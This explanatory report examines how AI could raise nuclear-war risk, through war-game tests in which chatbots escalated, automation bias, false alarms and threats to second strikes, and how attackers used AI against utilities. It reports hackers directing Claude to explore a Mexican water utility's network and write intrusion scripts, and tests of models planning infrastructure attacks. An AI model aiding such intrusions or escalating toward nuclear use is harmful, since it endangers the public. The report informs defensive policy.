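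Payne's results suggest the same worry. GPT-5.2 crossed the 450 threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline games also had more threatening storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. Even so, anyone who had tested the model only in games without a deadline would have judged it cautious.

These experiments can't be used to estimate how likely a deployed system is to start a war. They used general-purpose chatbots that newer models have since replaced, in games where mistakes had no real consequences, and Payne himself writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". They are better evidence that a developer could not show a model was safe to put in charge of weapons by watching it behave well in a few scenarios.

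### Would any leader hand over the decision?

P. W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, thinks this attention is misplaced. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to a machine, now or in the future. He worries more that AI will make humans more likely to choose war.

Some of Singer's reasons are technical. Enemies could feed a launch system false data, and AI has a poor record of resisting that kind of manipulation. There is also no training data from nuclear wars. Marion Messmer of Chatham House similarly argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that a system trained on other crises would be more likely to misread a nuclear one. Singer also cites existing laws and pledges, though he accepts that governments could change or ignore them.

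His main argument is political. He finds it absurd that leaders, who are confident in their own judgment, would give up the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed doing so would face a public outcry. An authoritarian leader would be even less willing, and China's rules reserve the launch order for the chairman of its Central Military Commission.

Singer also sees no military need to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Armed forces want AI to find and hit moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have already selected. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which was for making nuclear decisions.

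This argument is persuasive about a decision to strike first, but much less so about retaliation. A leader who sets up a dead hand keeps control until an attack kills him or cuts him off, and he decides in advance what happens then. Even a self-confident leader who wants personal control could choose this, since the system would carry out his wishes when his subordinates might not. The Soviet Union, a highly centralised dictatorship, built such a system, called Perimeter.

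Technical objections also carry less weight with a government that fears a disarming strike. It would compare an AI system with having no retaliation at all, and might accept a machine that it knew to be unreliable. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them. Depp and Scharre report that some American analysts have suggested a dead hand for the US too, as an answer to faster missiles and AI.

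A state could also end up delegating a launch without deciding to. Depp and Scharre call this "creeping automation", and nuclear-armed drones are their clearest example. Launching a missile is a decision to attack, but a navy could send an armed underwater drone on patrol just to signal resolve or prepare for a later order. From then on, the safety of its warhead would depend on the drone's software and communications. Russia is developing such a drone, Poseidon. The new American B-21 bomber will be able to fly without a crew. A general said in 2016 that it would always have a crew when carrying nuclear weapons, but Depp and Scharre point out that this was not official policy. The United States has lost control of drones before. In 2017 a small army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact.

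Singer's legal argument is the weakest of these arguments, because a later government can withdraw a policy. Depp and Scharre want Congress to write human control into binding law, as it did in the 1980s when it required an "affirmative human decision" for strategic missile defences. A law would be harder to undo than a policy, but a later Congress could still repeal it, and it would not bind Russia.

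Singer is probably right that no president or party leader will ask a chatbot to decide whether to start a nuclear war. The remaining danger comes mostly from states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. These states also have the strongest reason to refuse a ban or cheat on it.

### AI that runs a plant

Engineers have already let AI operate industrial equipment. In 2018 Google said that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors and chose new settings. A local control system checked these settings against safety limits before applying them, and staff could switch the AI off at any time. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that AI had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days.

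These reports come from companies that benefit from reporting success, and a 35-day trial is unlikely to reveal a fault that occurs once in ten years. Well-documented failures of AI in this role are harder to find, so the best evidence about what could go wrong comes from ordinary automation.

Suppose an AI controller on a power grid misreads a sensor and disconnects a healthy line. The electricity immediately shifts to neighbouring lines. If those are already heavily loaded, they may overheat, and their protective relays will disconnect them too, pushing more power onto the remaining lines. To prevent such a cascade, grid operators normally keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any single large component, so one faulty controller would usually cause only a local problem. The danger is greater if a utility installs the same model at dozens of substations, because unusual weather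 could lead every copy to make the same mistake at once.

Cascading failures have happened when several safeguards failed together. In August 2003 a software bug silenced the alarms at an Ohio utility, so its operators did not realise they were losing transmission lines, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

Plants also limit damage with interlocks, which are simple devices or circuits that stop equipment when a measurement passes a set limit, even if the main controller is set to keep it running. For example, a float switch can cut power to a pump when a tank is full. An interlock works equally well against a confused AI, a hacker and a careless employee if it has its own sensor and the controller can't change its settings.

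A protection of this kind failed at the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri in December 2005. The plant's automatic controls kept pumping water into a mountaintop reservoir that was already full, because the water-level gauges had come loose and were reading too low. Backup sensors should have stopped the pumps, but engineers had set them higher than the lowest part of the wall, so the water spilled over before it reached them. The wall collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of water, which swept away a family of five, who survived. Correctly placed sensors would have helped, but a ban on AI would not have, since the plant used none.

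If both the controller and the interlock fail, staff can often switch to manual operation, such as closing a valve by hand or opening a circuit breaker at the substation. This takes time and requires people who know the equipment. A utility that uses AI to cut its night shift might save money for years without noticing that nobody on site still knows how to run the pumps manually.

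## How AI can make nuclear war likelier while humans decide

Even if every nuclear-armed state obeys a ban on AI access to nuclear weapons and a person makes each launch decision, AI could still affect what that person sees, how serious an alarm looks, which responses are discussed and how much time is left to decide. It could also make rival governments more afraid of each other, so that more crises reach the point of a launch decision.

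### Between the sensor and the president

Satellites and radars pick up many things that are not missiles, and software discards most of them before an officer looks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it was likely to be a missile. Officers can still examine and reject a harmless object that such a filter lets through, but they can't examine a real missile that it discards.

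The software may then score the alarm, for example as "attack, 97 per cent confidence". A score like this often measures only how closely the signal resembles launches in the training data, so a test flight or a space rocket might score just as highly. An officer could easily misread it as the probability that an attack is under way. Agahi points out that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat.

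If nobody dismisses the alarm as false, an AI decision-support system could rank the president's options, which would require predicting how the enemy would respond to each one. Specialists at a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists considered such predictions a risky use of AI, and they thought AI was most dangerous where the stakes were high and real data scarce. A president with only a few minutes will probably discuss just the top few options, so a low ranking can keep an option from being discussed at all. No model ever chose a concession in the King's College simulations, which gives some reason to worry about which options an AI would rank highest.

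Some of the workshop's participants feared that faster analysis would leave leaders less time to think rather than more. Leaders who receive an answer quickly may feel they should act on it quickly, which speeds up the whole conflict. Singer adds that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous options came up in the first days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

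These risks can arise even if AI is kept out of nuclear command itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) is at least as worried about AI in the conventional intelligence systems alongside it. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI programme, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events. For instance, an analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports on enemy troop movements, and the summary might end up in a nuclear briefing that doesn't mention the chatbot. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

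Scharre and Depp wrote in War on the Rocks in June 2026 that the Pentagon is mostly adopting AI in these neighbouring areas, such as intelligence analysis and planning. But the areas are becoming more connected. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a Pentagon strategy that uses AI to "make sense" of data from all the armed services and plans to include nuclear command and control.

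### The Petrov case

The standard example of a person doubting a machine is Stanislav Petrov's response to a false alarm on 26 September 1983. He was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating, but Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he could not yet be sure. NYU DRI's *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines* recounts that a satellite had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

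He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars showed nothing.

A modern AI system could have undermined each of Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm. Officers would find it harder to distrust a system with an excellent record. If the software had merged satellite and radar data into one score, Petrov might never have learned that the radars disagreed. If it had also estimated American intentions, it might have offered a plausible explanation for a five-missile attack.

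Petrov's case alone cannot show how often people would doubt a machine, but it was not unique. American officers rejected false alarms in 1979, when somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live warning computers, and in 1980, when a computer chip failed. Both times they checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no missiles. They had a second source of information and enough time to consult it, so they did not need unusual courage or intuition.

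### Experiments on automation bias

The best experiments on automation bias in a military task use aircraft instead of missiles. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was their own military's or an enemy's. They then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively, and whether the advice was right.

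People who were least familiar with AI had a 19 per cent chance of changing their answer after getting its advice. The chance was highest, at 29 per cent, among people with moderate familiarity, and was 22 per cent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the AI was sometimes right.

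In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

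The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, the cadets in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. This measure cannot separate people who distrusted the AI from people who were confident in their first answer. Still, rejecting a machine's correct output can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

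The cadets' results suggest that training can reduce automation bias. But the cadets already knew more about AI than the public sample, who had taken the test three years earlier. They were also identifying pictures for a small amount of course credit, a very different situation from that of an officer who thinks missiles may be minutes away.

The advice in these experiments was also wrong about half the time. A good warning system would almost always be right, which may make its rare errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors when their automated help was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

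### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. In an invented example, the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years.

Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

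If AI cut false alarms tenfold, to 1,000 over the same period, an alarm would still have only a 9 per cent chance of being real (99 out of 1,099). The table compares this with adding a radar check to the original system.

| Invented warning system | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 10,000 | About 1 per cent |
| AI cuts false alarms tenfold | 99 | 1,000 | About 9 per cent |
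| Original, plus a radar that wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000 | 98 | 10 | About 91 per cent |
| Original, plus a radar that shares the satellites' errors and wrongly confirms half of false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | About 2 per cent |

An independent check from a second sensor helps far more than a large improvement to a single sensor. The check loses most of its value if both sensors make the same mistakes, which could happen if one AI model interprets the data from both.

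Whether the improved system makes war less likely also depends on how people react to it. If leaders using the original system launched in response to 1 false alarm in 100, there would be 100 mistaken launches over the whole period. The improved system would reduce that to 10 if people stayed as sceptical as before. But false alarms would now come about once in 270 years, so nobody on duty would ever have seen one. If leaders trusted these rarer alarms enough to act on 1 false alarm in 10, there would again be 100 mistaken launches.

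The result also depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack. If a crisis raised that chance to 1 in 1,000 per day, an alarm from the original system would have about a 91 per cent chance of being real. Leaders who wrongly believed they were in such a crisis would therefore have good reason to believe a false alarm. AI could contribute to a mistaken launch by making an enemy look more hostile than it is, even if it never affected the warning system.

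### Singer's three mechanisms

Singer thinks no government will let AI launch nuclear weapons, but he argues that AI is already making humans more likely to choose war. The mechanisms he describes are arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed.

**Arms racing.** States have often tolerated being militarily weaker than their rivals. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, and its fleet remained a threat throughout the First World War. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. Singer thinks leaders see AI differently, as a contest in which second place may be worthless and the loser may never catch up. Leaders also don't know which uses of AI will matter most. Each side therefore spends more, which alarms the other and leaves both feeling less secure.

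**Miscalculation.** Enemies can use AI for deception, such as deepfakes aimed at leaders, but Singer thinks self-deception is more dangerous. Before the First World War, many leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, which encouraged them to move quickly. They were wrong, and the result was four years of trench warfare. Singer sees a similar belief today that AI rewards whoever strikes first. Rivals also cannot count each other's AI capabilities as they count missiles, so they may overestimate them. In the 1950s, Americans feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but neither existed.

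**Machine speed.** Singer's main example is the hypersonic glide weapon, which manoeuvres in flight and can avoid sensors and defences. He says such weapons use AI-enabled guidance and could cut the time to verify an attack and choose a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Infrared satellites should still detect the rocket that launches the glider, but ground radars would detect the low-flying glider late. Leaders might therefore have to decide without the independent check that helped so much in the invented example. It is less clear how much of this danger comes from AI, since a manoeuvring weapon would shorten the warning whatever software steered it.

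Singer's historical cases show that arms races and misperceptions can be dangerous, but not how much AI adds to the danger. The Cold War arms race lasted four decades without a nuclear war. Singer also goes too far in dismissing the idea that leaders would ask an AI for advice on a nuclear strike. One reader replied to his article that a president would surely want to consult an exceptionally capable adviser, at least as one of many. A president who refused would still depend on briefings that AI may have helped to write.

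### Threats to a second strike

A state that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive an attack has a reason to launch them early. Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive mainly by hiding. AI could help find them, because drones can collect far more sensor data than crewed vehicles and image recognition can search it faster than people. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of China combining large numbers of underwater drones with AI models of ocean temperature and sound to look for American submarines. The United States has probably researched similar methods, and the Federation finds it hard to imagine a president telling the navy to stop that research.

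Russia and China have long worried about what the Federation calls a "splendid strike", in which the United States would destroy much of their nuclear force with precise conventional weapons, then use missile defences against whatever survived. Mobile launchers and submarines have made such a strike very difficult. AI that could track them and quickly plan hundreds of simultaneous attacks would make it look more feasible.

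Oliver Guest gives several reasons for doubt in *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (Rethink Priorities, last edited in 2023). Missiles in silos don't rely on hiding. An attacker who found a submarine would still have to destroy it, along with nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once. The United States could reportedly follow Soviet submarines from their bases for much of the Cold War, and no nuclear strike resulted. The Federation adds that AI could help China predict where American sensors are looking and hide its launchers better.

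These objections may reassure an analyst more than a government in a crisis, because the danger depends on what leaders believe. A state that wrongly thinks its submarines are visible has the same incentive to strike first as one whose submarines really are. It might also move more weapons into silos. Guest points out that this would encourage it to launch on warning, before incoming missiles could destroy the silos.

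AI-enabled cyberattacks could also threaten a state's ability to launch a second strike. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, describe how a rival might prepare such an attack. It would use AI to search procurement and logistics records for clues about what equipment the state's nuclear systems use, look for flaws in the software those systems run, and disguise its activity as ordinary network traffic. Spies and hackers could already do all of this, but AI could make it easy enough to try on many systems at once.

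Nobody outside government can say how vulnerable nuclear forces are. Some parts offer little to hack. British submarine captains, for example, carry letters telling them what to do if a nuclear attack destroys their government. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. If they do this better than attackers can exploit the flaws, AI could make second-strike forces more secure.

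A third country or a terrorist group might also hack the warning system to make it show a false attack, hoping to start a war between two other states. Guest suggests that even the possibility of hacking could do harm, because leaders who think somebody may have tampered with their sensors can no longer be reassured when those sensors show no attack.

### Conventional strikes on nuclear-related sites

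AI has made it possible to find and attack conventional targets much faster. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, the Maven Smart System, a targeting program that grew out of Project Maven, let 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps match the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Singer writes that American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 360 a day.

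Iran had no nuclear weapons. In a similar campaign against a state that has them, some targets would probably serve both its conventional and its nuclear forces. Avin and Amadae give satellites, intelligence systems and logistics as examples. An attacker might not know that a target has a nuclear role, and the defender might see the strike as an attempt to disarm its nuclear forces.

Suppose planners failed to recognise the nuclear role of 1 target in 1,000. In a campaign of 10,000 strikes, they would hit ten such sites. A person could have approved every strike without anybody deciding to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

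Human reviewers may miss such errors when targets arrive this quickly. Agahi warns against relying on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them, citing the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people.

### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

AI could also prevent some of these mistakes. Agahi suggests using it to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or to spot unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor. Either might have helped in past false alarms. A model might have recognised the sunlight that caused the Soviet satellite false alarm in 1983, if its training data included similar reflections. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also list greater confidence in warnings among the possible benefits of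 new commercial technology.

The invented example suggests that AI would help most as an extra check that works from its own data, while officers can still see each sensor's readings. Using it to merge the existing checks into a single verdict would help least.

Other uses carry little risk because people have time to verify the results. If AI predicts that a part in a missile is about to fail, a technician can inspect it. Participants in the Federation's workshop broadly agreed that maintenance was a good use, and Shanahan also includes weapon safety and security among the good uses.

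Governments that want AI mainly to give leaders more time to decide could gain that time in other ways. The Federation recommends that before adopting AI, governments compare it with changes in doctrine. For example, a state could plan to retaliate only after nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory. Its president would then not have to decide within minutes of an alarm, but the state would have to trust its ability to strike back after being hit.

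### A ceiling on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan propose judging nuclear command systems by how safe they are instead of by whether a human is in the loop. In their War on the Rocks article, they suggest that states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year. Each state could then choose whether to use AI, as long as its whole system stayed below that maximum.

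They borrow the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once relied mainly on lists of required safety features. In 1975 a major study estimated the probability of different accidents, and this approach became more common after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. By 1986 the regulator had set a benchmark that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be less than 1 in a million for each year a reactor operates.

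The method uses an event tree, which starts with a fault and multiplies the probabilities that each safeguard fails to stop it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI produces a false report of an attack once every ten years. Backup systems miss 1 in 100 of these reports, officers miss 1 in 100 of those that get past the backups, and leaders launch in response to 1 in 100 of those that reach them. The annual probability of a launch is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million.

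But these failures may not be independent. An error convincing enough to fool the backup systems is more likely to fool people too. If officers missed 1 in 5 of the errors that got past the backup systems, and leaders acted on 1 in 10 of those, the risk would be 1 in 50,000, which is 200 times the ceiling. Nobody has good data for choosing between these assumptions.

The historical record is also too short to show that the risk of an accidental launch is extremely low. No state has launched a nuclear weapon by accident in roughly 80 years. By a standard statistical rule, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the annual risk is below about 1 in 27. Showing in the same way that the annual risk is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million years without an accident.

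Reactor engineers face a similar problem, but they can test pumps and valves thousands of times and share the results. Nuclear command systems are secret, and according to Shanahan, no existing model or simulation can capture how the whole American system would behave in a real crisis. Attackers would also look for the weakest safeguard, and a software update could make earlier estimates obsolete.

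Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They write that states may be unable to estimate the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable figure is too high. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. Event trees could also show which safeguards matter most, even if nobody believed the final number. But the trees would not capture an arms race or a rival's fear for its submarines, so a state could stay within the risk ceiling and still make war more likely.

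### Is dangerous advice a form of control?

People on both sides of the argument over access bans can cite AI advice as evidence for their view. Supporters of a ban consider AI to be effectively in control when nobody can question its advice. The Federation fears that humans will end up in a loop "they no longer control or even fully understand". A broad enough ban could address this by keeping AI out of warning and briefing as well as launch.

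Critics reply that a rule about launch authority would not have helped, because nobody gave the AI any authority. In September 2026, Shanahan said in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the most consequential risks "may not come from giving AI direct authority over nuclear weapons". He thought they might instead come from AI changing what commanders believe and how fast they act.

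How we categorise a risk can change an estimate of what a ban would achieve. Guest guessed that AI made nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30 per cent more likely. He attributed 45 per cent of the added risk to threats to second strikes, 30 per cent to delegated launch authority, 20 per cent to worse information and 5 per cent to autonomous weapons. But he discussed excessive deference to AI warnings as a variant of delegation. Counting it as indirect leverage instead would put the share from direct control below 30 per cent. These are one researcher's rough guesses, and he assumed that AI would not transform society in that time.

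In practice, it matters more whether the person deciding could realistically have rejected the AI's advice. Rejecting it requires time, access to the original sensor data, a source that does not depend on the same AI, and knowledge that AI was involved. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. A ban on AI advice within nuclear command could help protect the ability to reject advice, but it would not cover conventional intelligence that reaches the president by other routes or stop a rival from using AI to look for submarines.

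## How hackers use AI against infrastructure

An access ban does not stop hackers from using AI to attack a plant. Hackers were sabotaging industrial equipment years before AI could write a working program, so the danger AI adds depends on which parts of an attack it makes easier.

### The stages of an attack

Attackers who want to disrupt a plant first have to find one. Some PLCs are reachable from the internet, and commercial search services catalogue them, so this step took little effort even before AI. A language model can still save hours by working out what kind of site each device on a long list probably belongs to.

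The attackers then need a way in, such as a stolen password, a deceptive email, a known software flaw that the plant has not fixed, or a controller that anyone can reach. Companies publish descriptions of flaws so that customers will fix them, but attackers read these too. Attackers used to need a skilled programmer to turn a description into a working tool. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, head of Frenos, which tests the defences of industrial systems. "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time," Proctor says, and the time is getting shorter.

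Attackers who break into a control system still have to work out what the equipment does. A controller's memory might hold the number 47 with no label to show whether it is a water level, a pump speed or a temperature. In *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks says attackers might once have had to obtain the device or study its manuals. Attackers can get an explanation of an unfamiliar controller in minutes from a model trained on such manuals. This is probably the stage where AI most reduces the expertise attackers need, since few hackers are also control engineers.

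The last stage is causing a physical effect, which can be easy or very hard. Locking the staff out of a controller takes little knowledge, but to wreck a turbine, attackers must know how that machine behaves under stress and get past interlocks they may be unable to reach over a network. A model can suggest which settings look dangerous, but attackers usually have no similar plant to practise on, and a failed attempt may alert the staff.

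### Sabotage before capable AI

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that copied itself between computers until it reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control network was isolated from outside networks by an air gap, so Stuxnet crossed on USB drives. It searched for Siemens PLCs connected to a particular arrangement of equipment and left other controllers alone. At Natanz it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and it may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. According to press reports, the United States and Israel built Stuxnet and rehearsed the attack on real centrifuges of the same type. Neither government has admitted responsibility.

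The first known blackout caused by hackers happened in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. The attackers, whom US prosecutors later identified as Russian military intelligence officers, had sent infected email attachments to power companies and then spent months studying their networks. They took over operators' computers at three regional companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later the same group blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time they used software that could send commands to the switches by itself, though it followed fixed instructions and contained no AI.

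These attacks required specialists, a government's money and long preparation, but cruder attacks never did. In 2023 hackers took over an internet-exposed controller at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Christopher Hills of the security company BeyondTrust says in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* that they then got into an operator screen that still had its default password and tried to shut down the pumps.

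So neither expert sabotage by a state nor crude disruption depends on AI. AI would matter most if it let people with ordinary skills carry out attacks that have so far required a state.

### Monterrey

The most detailed public evidence of AI in an attack on a utility comes from Monterrey, Mexico. In January 2026, unidentified hackers broke into the city's water and drainage utility as part of a wider campaign that stole data from several Mexican government organisations. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, analyses more than 350 files and other traces of the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The hackers used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to develop and deploy their tools, and OpenAI's GPT models for analysis.

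Once inside the utility's business network, the hackers had Claude explore it. Claude picked out a gateway to the industrial equipment as a valuable target, and the hackers tried a series of passwords on the gateway's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that anyone reached the control system, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*.

Claude helped with one of the harder stages by recognising industrial equipment that data thieves might have overlooked. But it had no new way to break in, and a password that nobody could guess was enough to stop the attack.

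### The attacks on American water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, during the Iran war, hackers attacked control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. A week later, the number of states had risen to at least 12, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. CISA has since said it observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem.

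*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports that the attackers reached exposed controllers remotely, changed their network addresses and set new passwords. Staff could no longer monitor the equipment and sometimes could not control it. At least one organisation found that somebody had altered the programs on its controllers at several sites. Outside contractors had given several of the victims similar network setups, which may have let the attackers reuse a successful method.

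Some systems lost pressure and others flooded. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so some utilities told customers to boil their water. These utilities also switched to manual operation, according to US officials cited in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026). Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* lists affected utilities, including one in Clayton County, Georgia, where a boil-water advisory covered 300,000 customers.

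Most places were less badly affected. Field Effect (2026), a security company, reported no boil-water advisories in Minnesota. One town there had its treatment plant shut down but kept its supply because it had water stored in a tower, according to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026). Michigan's nine affected systems kept operating safely.

US intelligence agencies think Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The timing fits, since the attacks came days after CISA updated a warning about Iranian-affiliated hackers and exposed PLCs. But the security company LevelBlue noted that no US agency had publicly blamed a specific state or group for the whole campaign, and called Iranian involvement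 a credible working hypothesis. Robert M. Lee, the head of Dragos, thinks it was "probably Iran" but warns that another country could stage such attacks to look Iranian.

The FBI and EPA alert does not mention AI, and the method it describes doesn't require it. The attackers may have used AI to sort through targets or work faster, but the public evidence doesn't show that they did. The water attacks are therefore good evidence of how exposed small utilities are, but they reveal little about what AI adds.

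### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

AI's role is much clearer in the advisory on Siemens S7 controllers that the NSA and its partner agencies published on 19 August 2026. The agencies write that unidentified attackers use AI to turn public information about these controllers into scripts, which they disguise as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and program. The attackers look for controllers exposed to the internet and exploit old software and default passwords.

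The targeted equipment ranges from small, old controllers to current models, including versions built to run safety functions. Stuxnet attacked controllers from the same Siemens family. Its makers needed to know Natanz in detail, and attackers using the scripts described in the advisory would still need to know their target that well. But they can use the scripts to read data from a plant and learn how it works, and the agencies think attackers are preparing for later disruption in this way.

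The agencies say that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. They give no measurements to support this and do not explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-written. They describe no physical damage from the scripts so far.

Proctor calls the activity the first half of an attack and says the second half takes little effort. That seems right if the attackers only want to stop a process or lock out its operators. To cause lasting damage, they would have to understand the machinery and defeat its protections, which is harder to learn from a published manual.

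Press coverage has tended to treat the Siemens scripts and the July attacks as one campaign. Sabin wrote that the device under threat had played a key role in the attacks on water systems, and Greig wrote that the advisory appeared to expand the campaign beyond water. Both campaigns targeted PLCs, but at the end of July the FBI had seen the water attackers interfere only with two series of controllers made by Rockwell Automation, a competitor of Siemens. The August advisory describes the Siemens activity as part of a wider threat and does not identify who is responsible.

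The best evidence for a connection is indirect. In an advisory on 22 July, federal agencies added Siemens and Schneider Electric to the brands that Iranian-affiliated hackers were known to be attacking. The same people could therefore be behind both campaigns, but the agencies had not said so by then. Citing the water attacks as damage done by AI assumes a link that nobody has established.

### The British power plant

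On 22 August 2026, the Telegraph reported that Iranian-linked hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name the plant (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). A government spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that the wider energy system was never at risk. The government did not formally attribute the attack (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*).

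The government has not explained how the hackers got in, what equipment they reached, or whether they stopped the generator themselves. An operator may shut a site down as a precaution. The owner of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, did this in 2021 after criminals attacked its business computers.

One analyst, Mueller, has "medium confidence" that the same group carried out the British and American attacks, but this does not show that the attackers used AI.

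Losing one small generator did not matter to the grid, but two specialists quoted in SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* are more concerned that such attacks could be repeated. Phil Tonkin of Dragos says that they are often "very repeatable" and that attackers could deploy them at scale. Rafael Narezzi of the security company Centrii notes that Britain's energy system increasingly depends on thousands of small sites that may each look insignificant.

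### How well AI plans an attack

To make such attacks repeatable, AI would have to plan them reliably. Frenos tested this with ten AI models, which it did not name. The researchers gave each model an objective and information about potential targets, and the model had to work out the steps to reach that objective. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*).

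| Models in the Frenos tests | Attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90 per cent |
| Three other models that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9 to 31.9 per cent |
| Best open-weight model from outside the United States | 36.2 per cent |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2 per cent |

These differences are hard to interpret without the models' names, because a model could score badly either from knowing little about industrial equipment or from refusing to help. A determined attacker might get round a refusal. The result for the open-weight model from outside the United States matters most for security policy, because no company can switch that model off, and a success rate of about a third is already useful to somebody who can run it repeatedly and check the results.

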